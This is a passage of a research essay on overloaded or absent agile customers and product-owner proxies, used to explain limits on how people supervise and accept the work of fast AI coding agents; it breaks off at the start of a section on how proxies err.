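# Customer availability and proxy product owners as limits on supervising fast AI agents

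## The customer's role in iterative work and in directing AI agents

In each short round of iterative development, a team builds a small piece of software, shows it to someone who represents its future users, and uses that person's reaction to decide what to build next. Agile methods such as Extreme Programming and Scrum work this way, so they depend on a customer or product owner who can answer questions and judge finished work within hours or days. Interview studies since the early 2000s have found that people in this role were overworked and that some teams had nobody in it.

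An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, for instance by writing code, running it and reading the error messages. Agents now produce work faster than people can review it. Someone still has to say what the work is for and whether the result is good enough, much as the customer does on an agile team. Studies of overstretched customers may therefore help explain the limits on supervising agents, depending on how closely the two jobs match.

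### One round of the cycle

Kent Beck set out Extreme Programming (XP) at the end of the 1990s in response to the older practice of specifying a whole system before designing, coding and testing it. In *Embracing Change with Extreme Programming*, Beck (1999) objected to that practice because users did not know exactly what they wanted, contradicted themselves and changed their minds, and because programmers could believe they were nearly finished when they were a third of the way through.

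In outline, a round of XP starts with the customer choosing the most valuable features from a pile of short descriptions called stories, using the programmers' cost estimates. The programmers build those features and show the customer the running result. The customer judges it, largely with functional tests he or she has specified for each story, and then corrects what is wrong or no longer wanted by choosing differently in the next round. An increment is a finished piece of work that someone can look at and judge in this way. Beck ran this loop at several scales at once, with releases every few months or sooner, iterations of a few weeks within each release, and tasks of a few days within each iteration.

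This needs little writing at the start. Beck thought a month was ample time to come up with the stories for a project of ten person-years, and each story had to fit on an index card. *Essential XP*, a short essay on these cards, explains that so little text can be enough because the card only identifies the requirement. The card would be a very bad specification on its own, but the customer explains the requirement in conversation, and an acceptance test then confirms that both sides meant the same thing.

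So the customer writes less in the first month but has to give more attention afterwards. When two programmers starting a task are unsure of its scope, Beck has them hold a fifteen-minute meeting with the customer. The textbook *Extreme Programming Installed* compares this kind of conversation to giving a driver directions from the passenger seat instead of leaving a note about the turn. If the street is closed, the passenger can suggest another way.

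### The on-site customer and the product owner

In XP, this person is the on-site customer. Beck's original definition is "A customer sits with the team full-time." His follow-up book, which early practitioners quote on the C2 wiki's *Onsite Customer* page, adds that this must be a real customer who answers questions, resolves disputes and sets small-scale priorities.

Practitioners disagreed on how much time that takes. *The Customer is Always Available*, a page of XP rules, calls for a full-time commitment on any project of significant size. *Onsite Customer* (2004) requires the customer to be physically present but allows them to keep a regular job, and says the customer is more commonly a team than one person.

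Scrum instead has a product owner, who decides what the team builds and in what order. In *The Scrum Guide*, still the official text, Schwaber and Sutherland (2020) make the product owner accountable for the value of the team's work and insist on one person, "not a committee". The product owner may delegate the work of the role but stays accountable for it. Scrum teams work in Sprints, fixed periods of a month or less, and draw their work from a product backlog, an ordered list of what the product still needs.

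| Duty | On-site customer | Product owner |
|---|---|---|
| Set priorities | Picks the stories for each release and iteration, and can change course midway | Orders the product backlog; only the product owner can cancel a Sprint |
| Answer questions | Sits with the programmers and answers at once where possible | Explains backlog items and renegotiates scope with the developers during a Sprint |
| Accept work | Specifies acceptance tests, runs them and accepts the release | Inspects increments with the team and stakeholders at the Sprint Review |
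| Speak for others | Turns the wishes of many users into one stream of requests | Represents the needs of many stakeholders in the backlog |

The roles differ most over acceptance. An XP customer formally accepts a release, but Schwaber and Sutherland's Scrum Guide has no such step. Developers check each increment against a Definition of Done, a quality standard, and the Sprint Review is a working session that should never become "a gate to releasing value". A Scrum team can therefore follow the guide fully and still release an increment to users before the product owner has an opinion of it.

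The last row of the table causes trouble in both methods because neither role has to go to someone who will use the software. A proxy is any person or program that answers or judges in place of the people the work is for. Even a good product owner is a proxy if they will never use the product. Cohn (2004), in *User Stories Applied*, accepts that teams often cannot get the users they need, but warns that others can only guess, since "only a real user knows". Mountain Goat Software's conference slides, *User Stories Applied Agile Software Development XP Denver 2003* (2003), list stand-ins including salespeople, trainers, former users and the users' own manager.

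A proxy needs more than knowledge of what users want. One contributor to the C2 wiki observed that a proxy can learn the requirements from occasional talks with the customer, but that disputes still arise when a decision has to be made. Someone then needs the authority to settle them.

### The same round with an agent

Suppose the manager of a small clinic wants a booking system but has little free time and cannot program, so an agent builds it. Receptionists will use the system all day, and patients will book through it. Such a case is plausible. *AgentSWE* (2026) notes that many users of coding agents are not engineers and simply describe what they need, and Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that non-developers are the fastest-growing group of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

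The manager goes through the same steps as Beck's customer. They choose a first feature, such as letting patients book a free slot, and describe it. The agent builds it and produces a working page. The manager tries the page, decides whether it is good enough, and types what should change.

Professionals follow much the same pattern. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers direct agents on their own tasks for about forty minutes each, then asked them to draw how they had supervised the work. The developers planned, and the plan also served as the agent's first instruction. While the agent ran, they monitored it or did something else. Then they reviewed the result and corrected it, either by prompting again or by editing the code themselves, which the clinic manager cannot do.

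The first of two changes is the pace. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of work by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. These figures come from interactive sessions around the turn of 2026, so they exclude agents left to run unattended. Still, the manager has as many occasions to answer questions and judge work in an afternoon as an XP customer might have had in weeks.

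The other change is that an agent may guess when nobody answers. Beck wrote that XP programmers "simply don't go ahead based on their own guesses", and that if a customer will not take part, perhaps the project does not deserve to continue. Agents do sometimes stop to ask. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches and another 13% were to clarify a vague request. But one developer whom Park and colleagues observed said that a plan never holds all of the intent, that the agent fills in some of the rest by guessing, and that the guesses only come to light in review. In *Extreme Programming Installed*, the customer was present to prevent this kind of guessing.

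Of the customer's duties, setting priorities mostly stays with the person directing the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

Developers also think acceptance should stay with humans. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) asked 171 users of coding agents who should do each of 19 tasks. In 83% of answers, the human was wholly or mainly responsible for deciding what a task must achieve to be acceptable, and in 86% for the final judgement that a change is ready to ship. By contrast, 66% would leave implementing a change and checking it with tests wholly or mainly to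 the agent. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn groups and their own contacts, and most respondents work in Germany. But the gap between the tasks respondents kept for humans and those they gave to the agent is large enough to take seriously.

The person directing an agent also still has to answer questions about the task, though often by correcting a misunderstanding after work has begun. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, those who stepped in while an agent worked mostly did so to correct a misunderstood task, and seldom to stop a risky action. The survey also points to a duty that an XP customer never had, approving the agent's individual actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action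 without a close look.

An agent helps the customer least with speaking for others. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026), a study of teachers who build apps with agents, points out that such an app persists after the conversation that produced it, with storage, permissions and other people who are affected by it. The clinic manager is in the same position. Knowing the field helps. In Anthropic's sessions, people whom the model rated as novices at their task reached a verified success 15% of the time, against 28 to 33% for everyone rated intermediate or better, while occupation made little difference. A manager who knows the clinic's rules about referrals and double appointments can probably direct an agent well, but that knowledge doesn't include what a patient sees on a small phone.

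A better plan might let the manager avoid most of this, and many developers are trying that approach. In the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues also analysed, some developers reported that a thorough plan let agents run for days without interruption. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) planned with the agent up front to reduce later review and repair. The evidence on plans is mixed. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 agent runs, in which suitable plans improved results, poor plans did worse than no plan, and agents frequently departed from their plans. A long plan is also a specification written at the start, and it works for people who already know what they want. Experienced developers changing code they understand often do, but a clinic manager commissioning a first booking system is much closer to Beck's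 users.

### Feedback rate, feedback delay and fidelity

A customer can fall short by being slow or by being wrong, and it is worth keeping these apart.

Feedback rate is how many questions or increments a person can answer or judge in a given time, counting only questions they have read and increments they have tried. A reflexive click on "approve" does not count. Feedback delay is the time between a question or finished increment and the person's response. The two are related, but a person with a decent rate can still have a long delay. If the clinic manager answers every question in one sitting on Friday, a question from Monday has still waited all week.

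Wake's *Extreme Programming for the Customer, Programmer, Manager* describes a marketing manager who moved into one room with a project team and liked being able to answer questions as they came up. The manager admitted that back in the office, a voicemail from the developers could wait a day or two. The manager knew just as much there, but the answers came later, and meanwhile the developers guessed or worked on something less important.

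Fidelity is how closely a judge's decisions match what the people served would want on reflection. The clinic manager might accept a form that requires a mobile number because reminders cut missed appointments, but the form would shut out patients who have no mobile phone. First reactions are a poor guide to what people would want on reflection. For example, receptionists may hate a new screen on the first day but refuse to give it up a month later.

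Closeness to the work helps a customer represent users' needs faithfully but does not guarantee it. In *Real Customer Involvement*, Shore and Warden (2008) describe a team whose on-site customers included a chemist who had used the software the team was replacing. She had many insights into what had and had not worked. Shore and Warden still advise teams to seek outside feedback through customer review boards, beta releases and user tests.

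Raising one quantity can lower the other. If the manager shows every increment to two receptionists before deciding, fidelity probably rises, but fewer increments get a proper review each week. If the manager has a second program judge the agent's work, far more increments get a verdict, but the fidelity of those verdicts is unknown. Fidelity is also much harder to measure. Anyone with a log can count and time answers, but no log records what patients would want on reflection.

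### Reviewing code and accepting work

Code review checks whether code works, is secure, and will be possible to maintain. Acceptance is the decision that an increment does what was wanted. The two are easy to confuse because both end in an approval, but XP gave them to different people. In *What is Extreme Programming?*, programmers work in pairs so that at least one other programmer reviews every line, while the customer defines the tests that show whether a feature is right.

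Work can pass one judgement and fail the other. The agent might write a clean, secure, well-tested booking page that a good reviewer would approve, but that fills every slot in the day when the receptionists need to hold some back for urgent cases. Or the manager and the receptionists might love a page that leaves patients' records open to anyone who guesses a web address.

Most agile studies ask customers and teams about their dealings with each other, and concern acceptance, whereas most data on agents concern code review. Programmers and agents usually submit work to a shared code base as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before somebody merges it. Pull requests leave records that researchers can count, but a high share of merged ones is weak evidence that anybody got what they wanted. Anthropic's June study comes closer to measuring acceptance, since a user's explicit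 approval can count as verified success. But passing tests or committed code can also count, and the company states that it could not ask users whether they got what they wanted.

The clinic manager judges only whether to accept the work. Nobody reviews the code unless the manager pays a programmer or assigns another agent to do it.

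## Interview studies of overloaded and absent customers

The customer is the only XP role for a non-developer, and the early XP books offered little guidance on how to do it, as Martin (2004) noted in *Exploring the XP Customer Role*. Beck and Fowler did warn, though, that a project with excellent people, tools and methods would still fail if its customer was not good enough. Angela Martin, Robert Biddle and James Noble spent about six years studying what the job was like for customers, and much of the evidence on overloaded customers comes from their work.

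This research began with three case studies, in which Martin, Biddle and Noble (2004) found that XP customers had a pressured and stressful role, and doubted that people could keep it up. Besides writing stories and checking finished work, these customers had to deal with funders, clients and end users, and keep the trust of both the developers and the wider business.

By 2009, when Martin, Biddle and Noble published *The XP Customer Team*, the study had grown to eleven XP projects and 66 interviewees, including customers, programmers, testers, coaches and senior managers. The researchers also observed the teams at work and asked interviewees to check the transcripts and findings. They gave the companies invented names such as KiwiCorp and OwlCorp.

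They used grounded theory, in which researchers start without a hypothesis, label what people tell them passage by passage, group the labels into broader categories, and use further interviews to fill the gaps. This produces an explanation of how something works but no estimate of how often it happens.

### Better than documents, but exhausting

In the doctoral thesis from this research, *The Role of Customers in Extreme Programming Projects* (2009), Martin reported that teams agreed an on-site customer was a drastic improvement on working from documents. A customer at EagleCorp explained that under the old method, people commented on a document and realised only when the product came out that somebody had got something wrong. With XP, this customer could draw on the intelligence of the whole group of developers while the product was still taking shape.

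The same customers were constantly under pressure and worked long hours. Martin concluded that the approach was getting excellent results but looked unsustainable, and called this a great risk to XP projects.

*Programmers are from Mars, Customers are from Venus* (Martin, Noble and Biddle, 2006), an earlier guide for practitioners, quotes a customer at KiwiCorp who loved the approach and wanted to use it again. A KiwiCorp customer also said, "We probably needed about three of me", and a customer at RavenCorp reported working 70 or 80 hours a week. On most of the projects, the main customer was clearly overloaded. Many of these customers burned out or left the organisation when the project ended, taking their knowledge of the product with them.

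The hours are what people reported in interviews, and XP may not be their only cause. The RavenCorp customer had "always" worked that much and didn't mind. Martin and colleagues joked that workaholics should apply for the job, so the role may attract people who would work long hours anywhere.

A users' representative at TernCorp had expected to split her time equally between the project and her ordinary job, and her department reassigned half of her ordinary work. The project soon needed her full time, but she had no chance to renegotiate. She worked longer hours and still could not keep all her other commitments.

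### Where the hours went

Martin and colleagues found that most questions about what the business wanted had no ready answer. Someone first had to get one from a large group of people who disagreed. A reader of Beck might instead picture a customer who already knows what the business wants and only has to be in the room to tell the programmers.

At EagleCorp, which sold software, that person was the product manager. He had to bring together senior executives, sales, marketing, operational support and the architect, as well as an advisory group of existing customers and representatives of possible new ones. He ran workshops to reach agreement on what to build, and had to renegotiate when new information arrived.

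Few projects stand alone, so somebody has to talk to the people in charge of security, infrastructure, deployment and neighbouring systems. Nobody at KiwiCorp was assigned this job, so the customer did it and spent about half of their time on integration problems.

Organisational politics could undo months of work. On one project, the operations department vetoed the launch at the final meeting. The development manager had chosen a junior person from operations for the steering group because he was available, but that person lacked the authority to make important decisions. On another project, the customer knew that nothing would get done if they waited for formal sign-off from everyone in the business. With guidance from a senior executive, the customer's team avoided the delay by assuming what people would agree to. The project succeeded, though the team had guessed on behalf of the people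 the software was for.

Customers also had administrative work, such as writing down stories, tracking their progress, printing cards and booking rooms. Overloaded customers either neglected this work and lost stories, or did the work at night.

Martin and colleagues concluded that the XP customer is always a team, even when everyone on the project can name "the customer". They found ten roles in this team, and a person could fill several roles or share one with others.

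| Role | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Negotiator | Gets stakeholders to agree and gives programmers a single answer; usually the official on-site customer |
| Diplomat | Belongs to one group of users or specialists and speaks for it |
| Super-Secretary | Keeps track of stories and paperwork, and stands in for the Negotiator |
| Customer Coach | Supports the rest of the customer team and helps them learn the work |
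| Geek Interpreter | Helps the customer understand programmers and talk to them |
| Political Advisor | Knows whose agreement counts and which rules can bend |
| Technical Liaison | Deals with related projects and specialist technical groups |
| Acceptance Tester | Tests the software from the customer's side |
| User Interface Designer | Works out how people will use the software |
| Technical Writer | Writes the guides for users |

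The exact count of ten roles is not very meaningful, because other researchers could have divided the same interviews differently. The 2006 guide had nine roles and listed a counsellor for customers among its practices. By 2009 a similar figure, the Customer Coach, had become the tenth role. There is better support for the finding that most of these roles had no official place on the team. Customers usually found the help informally, as they needed it, because they had so little guidance on how to set up the customer role.

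A customer's hours on a project are therefore a poor guide to how many questions they can answer. If integration problems take up half the week, stakeholders and programmers have to share the other half. Adding programmers produces more questions and increments, but the same few people still have to get stakeholders to agree. Faster agents would have the same effect. An agent might take over some of the technical liaison and most of the administration, but the clinic manager would still have to get doctors and receptionists to agree on which appointments patients may book for themselves.

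The Super-Secretary could also become an unofficial proxy for the customer. At SparrowCorp, when programmers thought they had finished a story and the customer was not around, they asked the team's tester whether it was done. This was reasonable, since she worked closely with the customer and knew the stories well, but it meant that acceptance had passed to her without anyone deciding that it should. The Super-Secretary always had another job on the project and could become as overloaded as the customer. In one case she had recently left, and the team was only then finding out how much work she had been doing.

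### Practices that helped

*XP Customer Practices* (Martin, Biddle and Noble, 2009) describes eight practices that reduced customers' workload or brought more of the right people into contact.

Three practices are mostly about planning and preparation. In a Customer Boot Camp, customers learn the method and their part in it before the project starts, though one customer at OwlCorp came out understanding only "bits and pieces" and learned the rest by doing it. Big Picture Up-Front is a short period of agreeing on direction before programming begins, which took 14 days at TernCorp. Re-calibration is a regular revision of the plan once the team knows how fast it really works. It is important because Martin and colleagues had found that, about three months into every project, it became clear that the customer would not get everything promised. The customer then had to persuade the organisation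 to accept a smaller plan while still supplying the programmers with stories.

The most telling case supports Customer's Apprentice, the practice of having a programmer work in the customer's role. Programmers at SwiftCorp were growing frustrated because their customer gave them stories with too little detail, and sometimes too few stories to fill an iteration. One programmer offered to help write them, expecting it to be easy, but found that he had to track down people in the business and get each of them to explain what they wanted. According to the team's coach, this humbled the programmers a little and repaired their relationship with the customer. The customer got some help, and the programmers stopped treating the customer as the obstacle. Martin and colleagues recommended at least a full iteration in the role, since a shorter stint doesn't show a programmer all the demands on the customer's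 time.

A Programmer Holiday reduces the amount of work that reaches the customer. Two and a half months into one project, the customer team did not know what the third release should contain and needed time to think, while the programmers had a backlog of technical repairs. The programmers spent a whole iteration on technical tasks of their own choosing while the customer team stepped away to plan the release. The idea came partly from the researchers' own findings, and they describe the situation as one they faced themselves, so the case is more a successful trial of a remedy on one project than a discovery about what teams already did.

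Pausing ten salaried programmers so that the person reviewing their work can catch up is expensive. It should cost much less to pause AI agents, where the main drawback is the delay. A manager who feels behind can leave the agents idle for a few days, but people under pressure to deliver may not do so.

Customer Pairing puts two people in the customer role. At OwlCorp, two end users worked together nearly all the time and seldom made a decision alone. At SparrowCorp, two business analysts each looked after about six of the regions that would use the system, then agreed on one answer for the developers. The OwlCorp pair gave each decision a second opinion, which probably improved fidelity, but two people discussing every question don't answer twice as many as one person would. SparrowCorp's division of labour got more done, but it relied on one analyst's understanding of each region.

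Pairs of customers could also confuse programmers by giving them different directions. Programmers sometimes played the two customers off against each other until they got the decision they preferred. Martin and colleagues considered this a smaller problem than a burned-out customer, who could cause the whole project to fail.

The remaining two practices bring in people beyond the customer team. Programmer On-site sends programmers to see users at work. In a Roadshow, the team demonstrates working software to the wider group of users and stakeholders. EagleCorp's advisory group of customers met about four times a year, twice in person for several days and twice online for two hours. The product manager judged the work between those meetings and could answer programmers quickly, but people who used the product might not react to a new feature for three months. One EagleCorp programmer felt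 bad that the developers never talked to customers and only "get features".

### Customers who weren't there

The customers in these studies were tired, but they were present. On many other projects the trouble was getting one at all.

In the summer of 2001, before Martin's first case studies, Bernhard Rumpe and Astrid Schröder collected questionnaires from 45 XP projects around the world. *Quantitative Survey on Extreme Programming Projects* (Rumpe and Schröder, 2014) reports that respondents named the frequent absence of the customer as one of the greatest risks to their projects. They said that the customer was busy on other projects, that the team could not persuade anyone to take part, or that the company's culture ruled out a customer who sat with the developers. One respondent thought people in software still saw engineers and users as adversaries, which made it very hard to bring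 a non-technical person into the team as an equal. On other projects, a customer was available but could not set priorities, or lacked the time or competence to write stories.

A decade later, Rashina Hoda, James Noble and Stuart Marshall found much the same problem in New Zealand and India. *The impact of inadequate customer collaboration on self-organizing Agile teams* (2011) reports their three-year grounded theory study of 30 agile practitioners from 16 software organisations. Customers were less involved than agile methods demand, which was one of the biggest challenges the teams faced. As a result, teams had trouble gathering requirements and getting them clarified, and they lost productivity and business.

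Hoda's doctoral research was larger, with 58 practitioners from 23 organisations in the same two countries. It examined how agile teams come to organise themselves, though such teams still depend on someone outside the team to say what their work is for. *Self-Organizing Agile Teams* (Hoda, 2021) identifies the level of customer involvement and support from senior management as the two critical factors in a team's environment.

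In *Rabu Workflow*, the practitioner James Shore writes that the people best qualified to be customers usually don't want the role. It goes instead to overworked product owners who serve several teams part-time and often have little power to decide. They pass questions on to the real decision makers, which leads to delays and defects. In Shore's experience, many established agile teams are now short of customers rather than programmers. He had some reason to stress this shortage because he was introducing a workflow designed around it, but similar chains of relayed questions appear in the research.

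The problem persisted in late 2024, when Jan-Niklas Meckenstock and Victoria Wallmichrath interviewed 19 experts in agile development from 14 organisations, most of them in Germany. *Adapt and Overcome* (Meckenstock and Wallmichrath, 2025) links low customer involvement to several kinds of damage. Eleven experts described vague or incomplete requirements, ten described products that did not match what the customer had wanted, and four described features that no one used. Six described delays, for instance when the next step depended on a decision nobody had made. One expert, a Scrum Master, said that product owners who cannot check requirements with a customer have to pull something "out of thin air".

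That remark shows how a customer's absence can go unnoticed. The teams had a product owner, but the product owner needed answers from a customer further away and guessed when those didn't come. The programmers got a prompt answer either way and could not easily tell when it was a guess.

### Replacing the customer's judgement or getting it more cheaply

Teams with too little customer involvement usually kept using agile methods. Hoda and colleagues used the name "Agile Undercover" for the strategies these teams used to practise agile despite customers who took too little part or whose involvement did little good. The name also suits some projects in the 2001 survey, where a few teams were running what respondents called guerrilla XP, in one case without telling the customer.

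Some of these strategies replace the customer's judgement with someone else's, which removes the wait for the customer but risks decisions the customer would not have made. Others make the customer's own judgement easier to get, but the team can still go only as fast as the customer's time allows.

The substitutes in the 2001 survey belong to the first kind. Rumpe and Schröder found project managers, salespeople and even programmers acting as customers. A programmer who judges whether a feature is what users wanted is checking it against the same guess the team used to build it. The Super-Secretary at SparrowCorp was a better-informed replacement because she worked with the real customer every day.

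Meckenstock and Wallmichrath list nine measures for low customer involvement, and most of them leave the judgement with the customer. Some lower the cost of giving it:

- Shared chat channels let the customer answer without a meeting.
- Visits save the customer a journey, and story mapping done together gathers many small decisions into one session.
- In what one expert called a Pac-Man approach, the team keeps feeding the customer small, appealing pieces of finished work, so that taking part becomes rewarding.

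Other teams asked for more of the customer's time by sending repeated inquiries, showing customers the consequences of their silence, or requesting an on-site customer. A few appealed to managers above the customer, which one expert described as unpleasant and a source of further pressure.

The ninth measure, a technical consultant, is harder to classify because the consultant can either pass on the customer's judgement or replace it. Five of the experts used such a consultant, a person on the customer's side who manages the customer's part of the development and can answer quickly. If the consultant finds out what the users think and tells the team, the team gets the customer's judgement with less effort. But experts also used these consultants as a "firewall" against changing requirements. In that role, the consultant decides in the customer's place which changes are worth passing to the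 team. The same person can do both, and probably will when the customer is slow to reply.

Nobody knows how well any of this works, because the experts only described what they did and what they thought of it, and nobody compared their results with those of teams that did something else. Field studies of product owner teams and other proxies give more detail about the mistakes these replacements make.

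The Pac-Man approach also looks less promising once agents build the software. It relies on customers finding finished work worth their attention. An agent can produce ten versions of a booking page in a morning, and a busy manager may well be less keen to look at the tenth than the first.

### How common the problem is, and whose fault

Even taken together, these studies can't show that most agile teams lack a proper customer, because interviewers choose people who have something to tell them. They could find thirty practitioners who struggle with absent customers even if thousands of others don't.

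The 2001 survey was an early attempt to measure the problem. Of the 45 projects, 55% had more than one person acting as customer, 25% had one, and about 5% had none. Another 14% left the question blank, and Rumpe and Schröder suspected that they had no on-site customer either. Even if they were right about all of these, fewer than one project in five had nobody in the role. The finding that missing customers were a leading risk makes more sense given that some of these "customers" were programmers and salespeople, and that respondents complained of customers who existed but weren't available. The survey didn't count either group.

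The sample was also small and made up of XP supporters. The researchers found respondents through mailing lists, personal contacts and the internet. All of them intended to keep advocating XP, and none called their project a failure. Teams whose customer had disappeared and whose project had failed were unlikely to respond. But people who believe in a method also have a motive to blame the customer when it disappoints, so the direction of the survey's bias is unclear.

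Not everyone who lacked a customer suffered for it. One respondent called not having one very dangerous because the team lost focus. Another thought it "not too dangerous" because the requirements were clear and the team met regularly. A third had a customer but didn't need him on site all the time. A customer's absence seems to do the most harm when people are still working out what they want, which is the situation XP was designed for.

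No good later survey has measured how many teams have absent customers. Meckenstock and Wallmichrath took their six problems, including low customer involvement, from an earlier literature review and asked every expert about each one. Ten of the 19 experts described mismatched products, but that doesn't mean about half of teams have absent customers. The earlier review treats the problem as frequent, but reviews count what researchers write about. A proper measure would need a broad sample of projects, a definition of availability such as questions answered within a day, and answers from customers as well as developers.

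The lack of customer accounts also makes it harder to say who was to blame. Rumpe and Schröder had no access to customers. Meckenstock and Wallmichrath spoke to developers, coaches, Scrum Masters, product owners and managers, but to nobody on the buying side. A customer might have said that the team asked badly, asked too often, or built the wrong thing after a clear answer. In Meckenstock and Wallmichrath's study, most developers considered pressure to deliver the worst problem, and mainly product owners and Scrum Masters put low customer involvement first, so the complaint was not simply one of programmers against customers.

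Martin and colleagues have stronger evidence here because they interviewed customers themselves. The SwiftCorp case shows blame being misplaced and then corrected. The programmers were right that stories arrived late and with little detail, but wrong to think that the customer was failing at a simple job. Anyone who sees only an unanswered question could easily make the same mistake about a person supervising a queue of agents.

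Another weakness of the sample is that Martin and colleagues presented the practices as those of successful XP teams, with no failed projects for comparison. Failed teams might have had Super-Secretaries and Roadshows too. The papers from 2004 to 2009 also draw on one research programme, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations of each other. Hoda's work came from the same university, and Noble co-wrote both sets of studies. The German interviews and the 2001 survey are more independent, and it is reassuring that people with no connection to Wellington describe the same trouble.

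None of the interviewers measured how much of a customer's day the programmers need. On one project that kept time records, the programmers needed only 21% of the on-site customer's effort. That is hard to reconcile with 70-hour weeks unless customers spend most of their time on something other than answering programmers.

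## Field studies of proxies

When customers have no time, developers usually ask a proxy instead, such as a business analyst, a product manager, a salesperson or a colleague. They did this before agile methods existed. Keil and Carmel (1995), in *Customer-Developer Links in Software Development*, studied how 17 companies had found out what customers wanted on 31 projects, and many of those projects had relied on proxies.

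### Direct and indirect links

Six of the companies built software for their own staff, and eleven built packages for sale. Keil and Carmel used the word "link" for any technique or channel through which customers and developers exchange information, such as an interview, a prototype or a support line. A link is direct when customers and developers deal with each other, and indirect when they communicate through an intermediary or when the developers treat a surrogate as if he or she were the customer. A surrogate is by definition a proxy, while an intermediary becomes one by answering a question instead of passing it to the customer.

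At each company, a development manager picked one project that had gone relatively well and one that had gone relatively badly, then went through a list of 15 possible links in an interview of about two hours. Comparing two projects from the same company holds its culture and habits roughly constant. In 11 of the 14 complete pairs, the better project had used more links. The better projects used an average of 5.4 links, compared with 3.2 for the worse ones.

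Keil and Carmel also advised developers to rely less on intermediaries and surrogates, but the evidence for this advice is weaker. Ten of the 14 worse projects had at most one direct link, and many managers partly blamed stand-ins for what went wrong. However, the researchers reported no matching count for the better projects, and a project with only three links of any kind has little room for direct ones. The managers also knew how each project had ended when they explained it. Hindsight clearly affected their ratings, because they tended to rate a link lower if they had used it on a bad project, so the researchers published ratings from the successful projects only.

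Even in those ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, direct contact did not always score highest. Managers of in-house projects gave 5.0 to structured workshops with customers and 2.8 to IT staff who explained users' needs to the developers. At the package companies, more than 90% of projects relied to some extent on marketing and sales staff, who also got 2.8. But the support line, which is also an indirect link, got the highest rating at those companies, 4.3. Each average covers only four to nine projects, so small differences are not meaningful, but the gap between support and sales is fairly large.

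Keil and Carmel attributed the gap to how the companies treated their support staff. Many had invested heavily in them and trusted their reports, and at two toolmakers the support staff were in constant contact with the developers. Keil and Carmel also suggested that improving an existing product takes less direct contact with customers than inventing a new one. That seems right, since support staff hear every day what goes wrong with the current version, but hear much less from people who gave up on the product or never bought it.

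Developers can also be proxies. At one small company that made programming tools, the development manager said that finding out the requirements was easy "because we were our own customers". This is reasonable when the developers use the product every day. The programmers Rumpe and Schröder found acting as customers were in a worse position if they were building for people whose jobs they had never done.

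### Teams of product owners

On large agile projects, a group usually stands in for the customer. For *How Product Owner Teams Scale Agile Methods to Large Distributed Enterprises*, Bass (2014) interviewed 46 practitioners at eight international companies, most of which had customers in one country and developers in India. The projects had between 12 and 1,000 people. The sponsor was usually a senior executive who lacked the time to work out the requirements in detail or explain them to so many developers. Business analysts, product managers, project managers and others shared that work instead, sometimes without anyone calling them a team.

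Bass used grounded theory, as Martin had, and found nine functions within the product owner's role. Some focus on gathering information for decisions, and the rest on sharing information with others.

| Function | What the person does | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Groom | Gathers requirements from clients and keeps the backlog up to date | Decide |
| Prioritiser | Ranks requirements by value and settles conflicts between parts of the client's business | Decide |
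| Release master | Manages and approves release plans | Decide |
| Risk assessor | Judges technical complexity and gaps in the team's skills | Decide |
| Communicator | Connects people at different sites | Pass on information |
| Traveller | Spends time with the client and brings back first-hand knowledge | Pass on information |
| Intermediary | Deals with senior executives and explains the business to developers | Pass on information |
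| Technical architect | Coordinates the technical design across teams | Pass on information |
| Governor | Makes sure teams follow company standards | Pass on information |

The distinction helps explain why a larger team may not answer questions any faster. One company sent five or six people to the client's site for every 70 or so working offshore. These travellers can tell developers how the client works now, which saves a long wait for facts. But if two departments want different things, a prioritiser with enough seniority must still settle the question, however many travellers there are.

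In practice, the line between passing on information and making decisions is blurred. Bass classed the technical architect among those who spread information, but also described architects designing the architecture they spread. An intermediary who explains the business to a developer is only passing on information, but makes a decision when answering a question about something the executives never discussed.

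None of the nine functions is mainly about accepting finished work, although the release master checks that a release has met its targets for quality and scope. In a conference poster on the product owner role, Bass, Beecham and colleagues (2018) combined interviews from large companies with a close study of one team at a medium-sized Irish firm. Their revised list includes a gatekeeper, who decides whether a feature is complete enough to release, which is a narrower question than whether users wanted it.

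*Tailoring Product Ownership in Large-Scale Agile*, by Bass and Haxby, draws on interviews with 93 practitioners from 21 organisations over eight years. It treats the sponsor as a separate role in the team. A chief executive might "own" a project but would hand it to a named product owner, who met the sponsor regularly and was easier for everyone else to reach. Good sponsors still attended the important demonstrations. The paper's list of behaviours to avoid includes a sponsor who "Delegates challenges and believes in magic" and an intermediary who "wants to put own stamp on everything".

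This arrangement is meant to get quick answers from the intermediary and fidelity from the sponsor's occasional visits. It is sensible, but the advice is based on what experienced product owners and their managers said they valued, and nobody tested it against results. The two sets of interviews, with 46 and 93 practitioners, probably also overlap, so the numbers shouldn't be added. More than half of those in the earlier study worked for a single company, and only one had the job title "product owner". Bass cautioned that the findings do not carry over to small and medium-sized companies, which face different pressures.

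Product owners who work as a team also have to stay in agreement with each other. For *The Product Owner in Large-Scale Agile*, Berntzen, Moe and Stray observed a public transport programme in which nine product owners served 13 development teams. At one regular meeting, the product owners spent up to an hour taking turns to report their teams' progress. Some sat on the floor and answered messages on their phones. One compared the hours spent with the insights gained and said "it doesn't add up". Most thought the aim of the meeting was useful, and they got a lot done by walking over to each other's desks, but the meetings left them less time for developers.

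Sharing out the work may not remove the conflicts within the role either. In *The Multiplex Nature of the Customer Representative Role*, a qualitative case study, Maruping and Matook (2020) examined how customer representatives handle demands that partly complement and partly contradict each other. They concluded that the role is "multiplex", meaning that it has several versions with different orientations. For example, a representative might press the developers for a feature and later explain to users why the developers had good reason to drop it. A developer who asks the same representative the same question twice may well get different answers.

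### How proxies get it wrong

The field studies contain enough detail to separate four sources of proxy error, though a single proxy can suffer from several of them.

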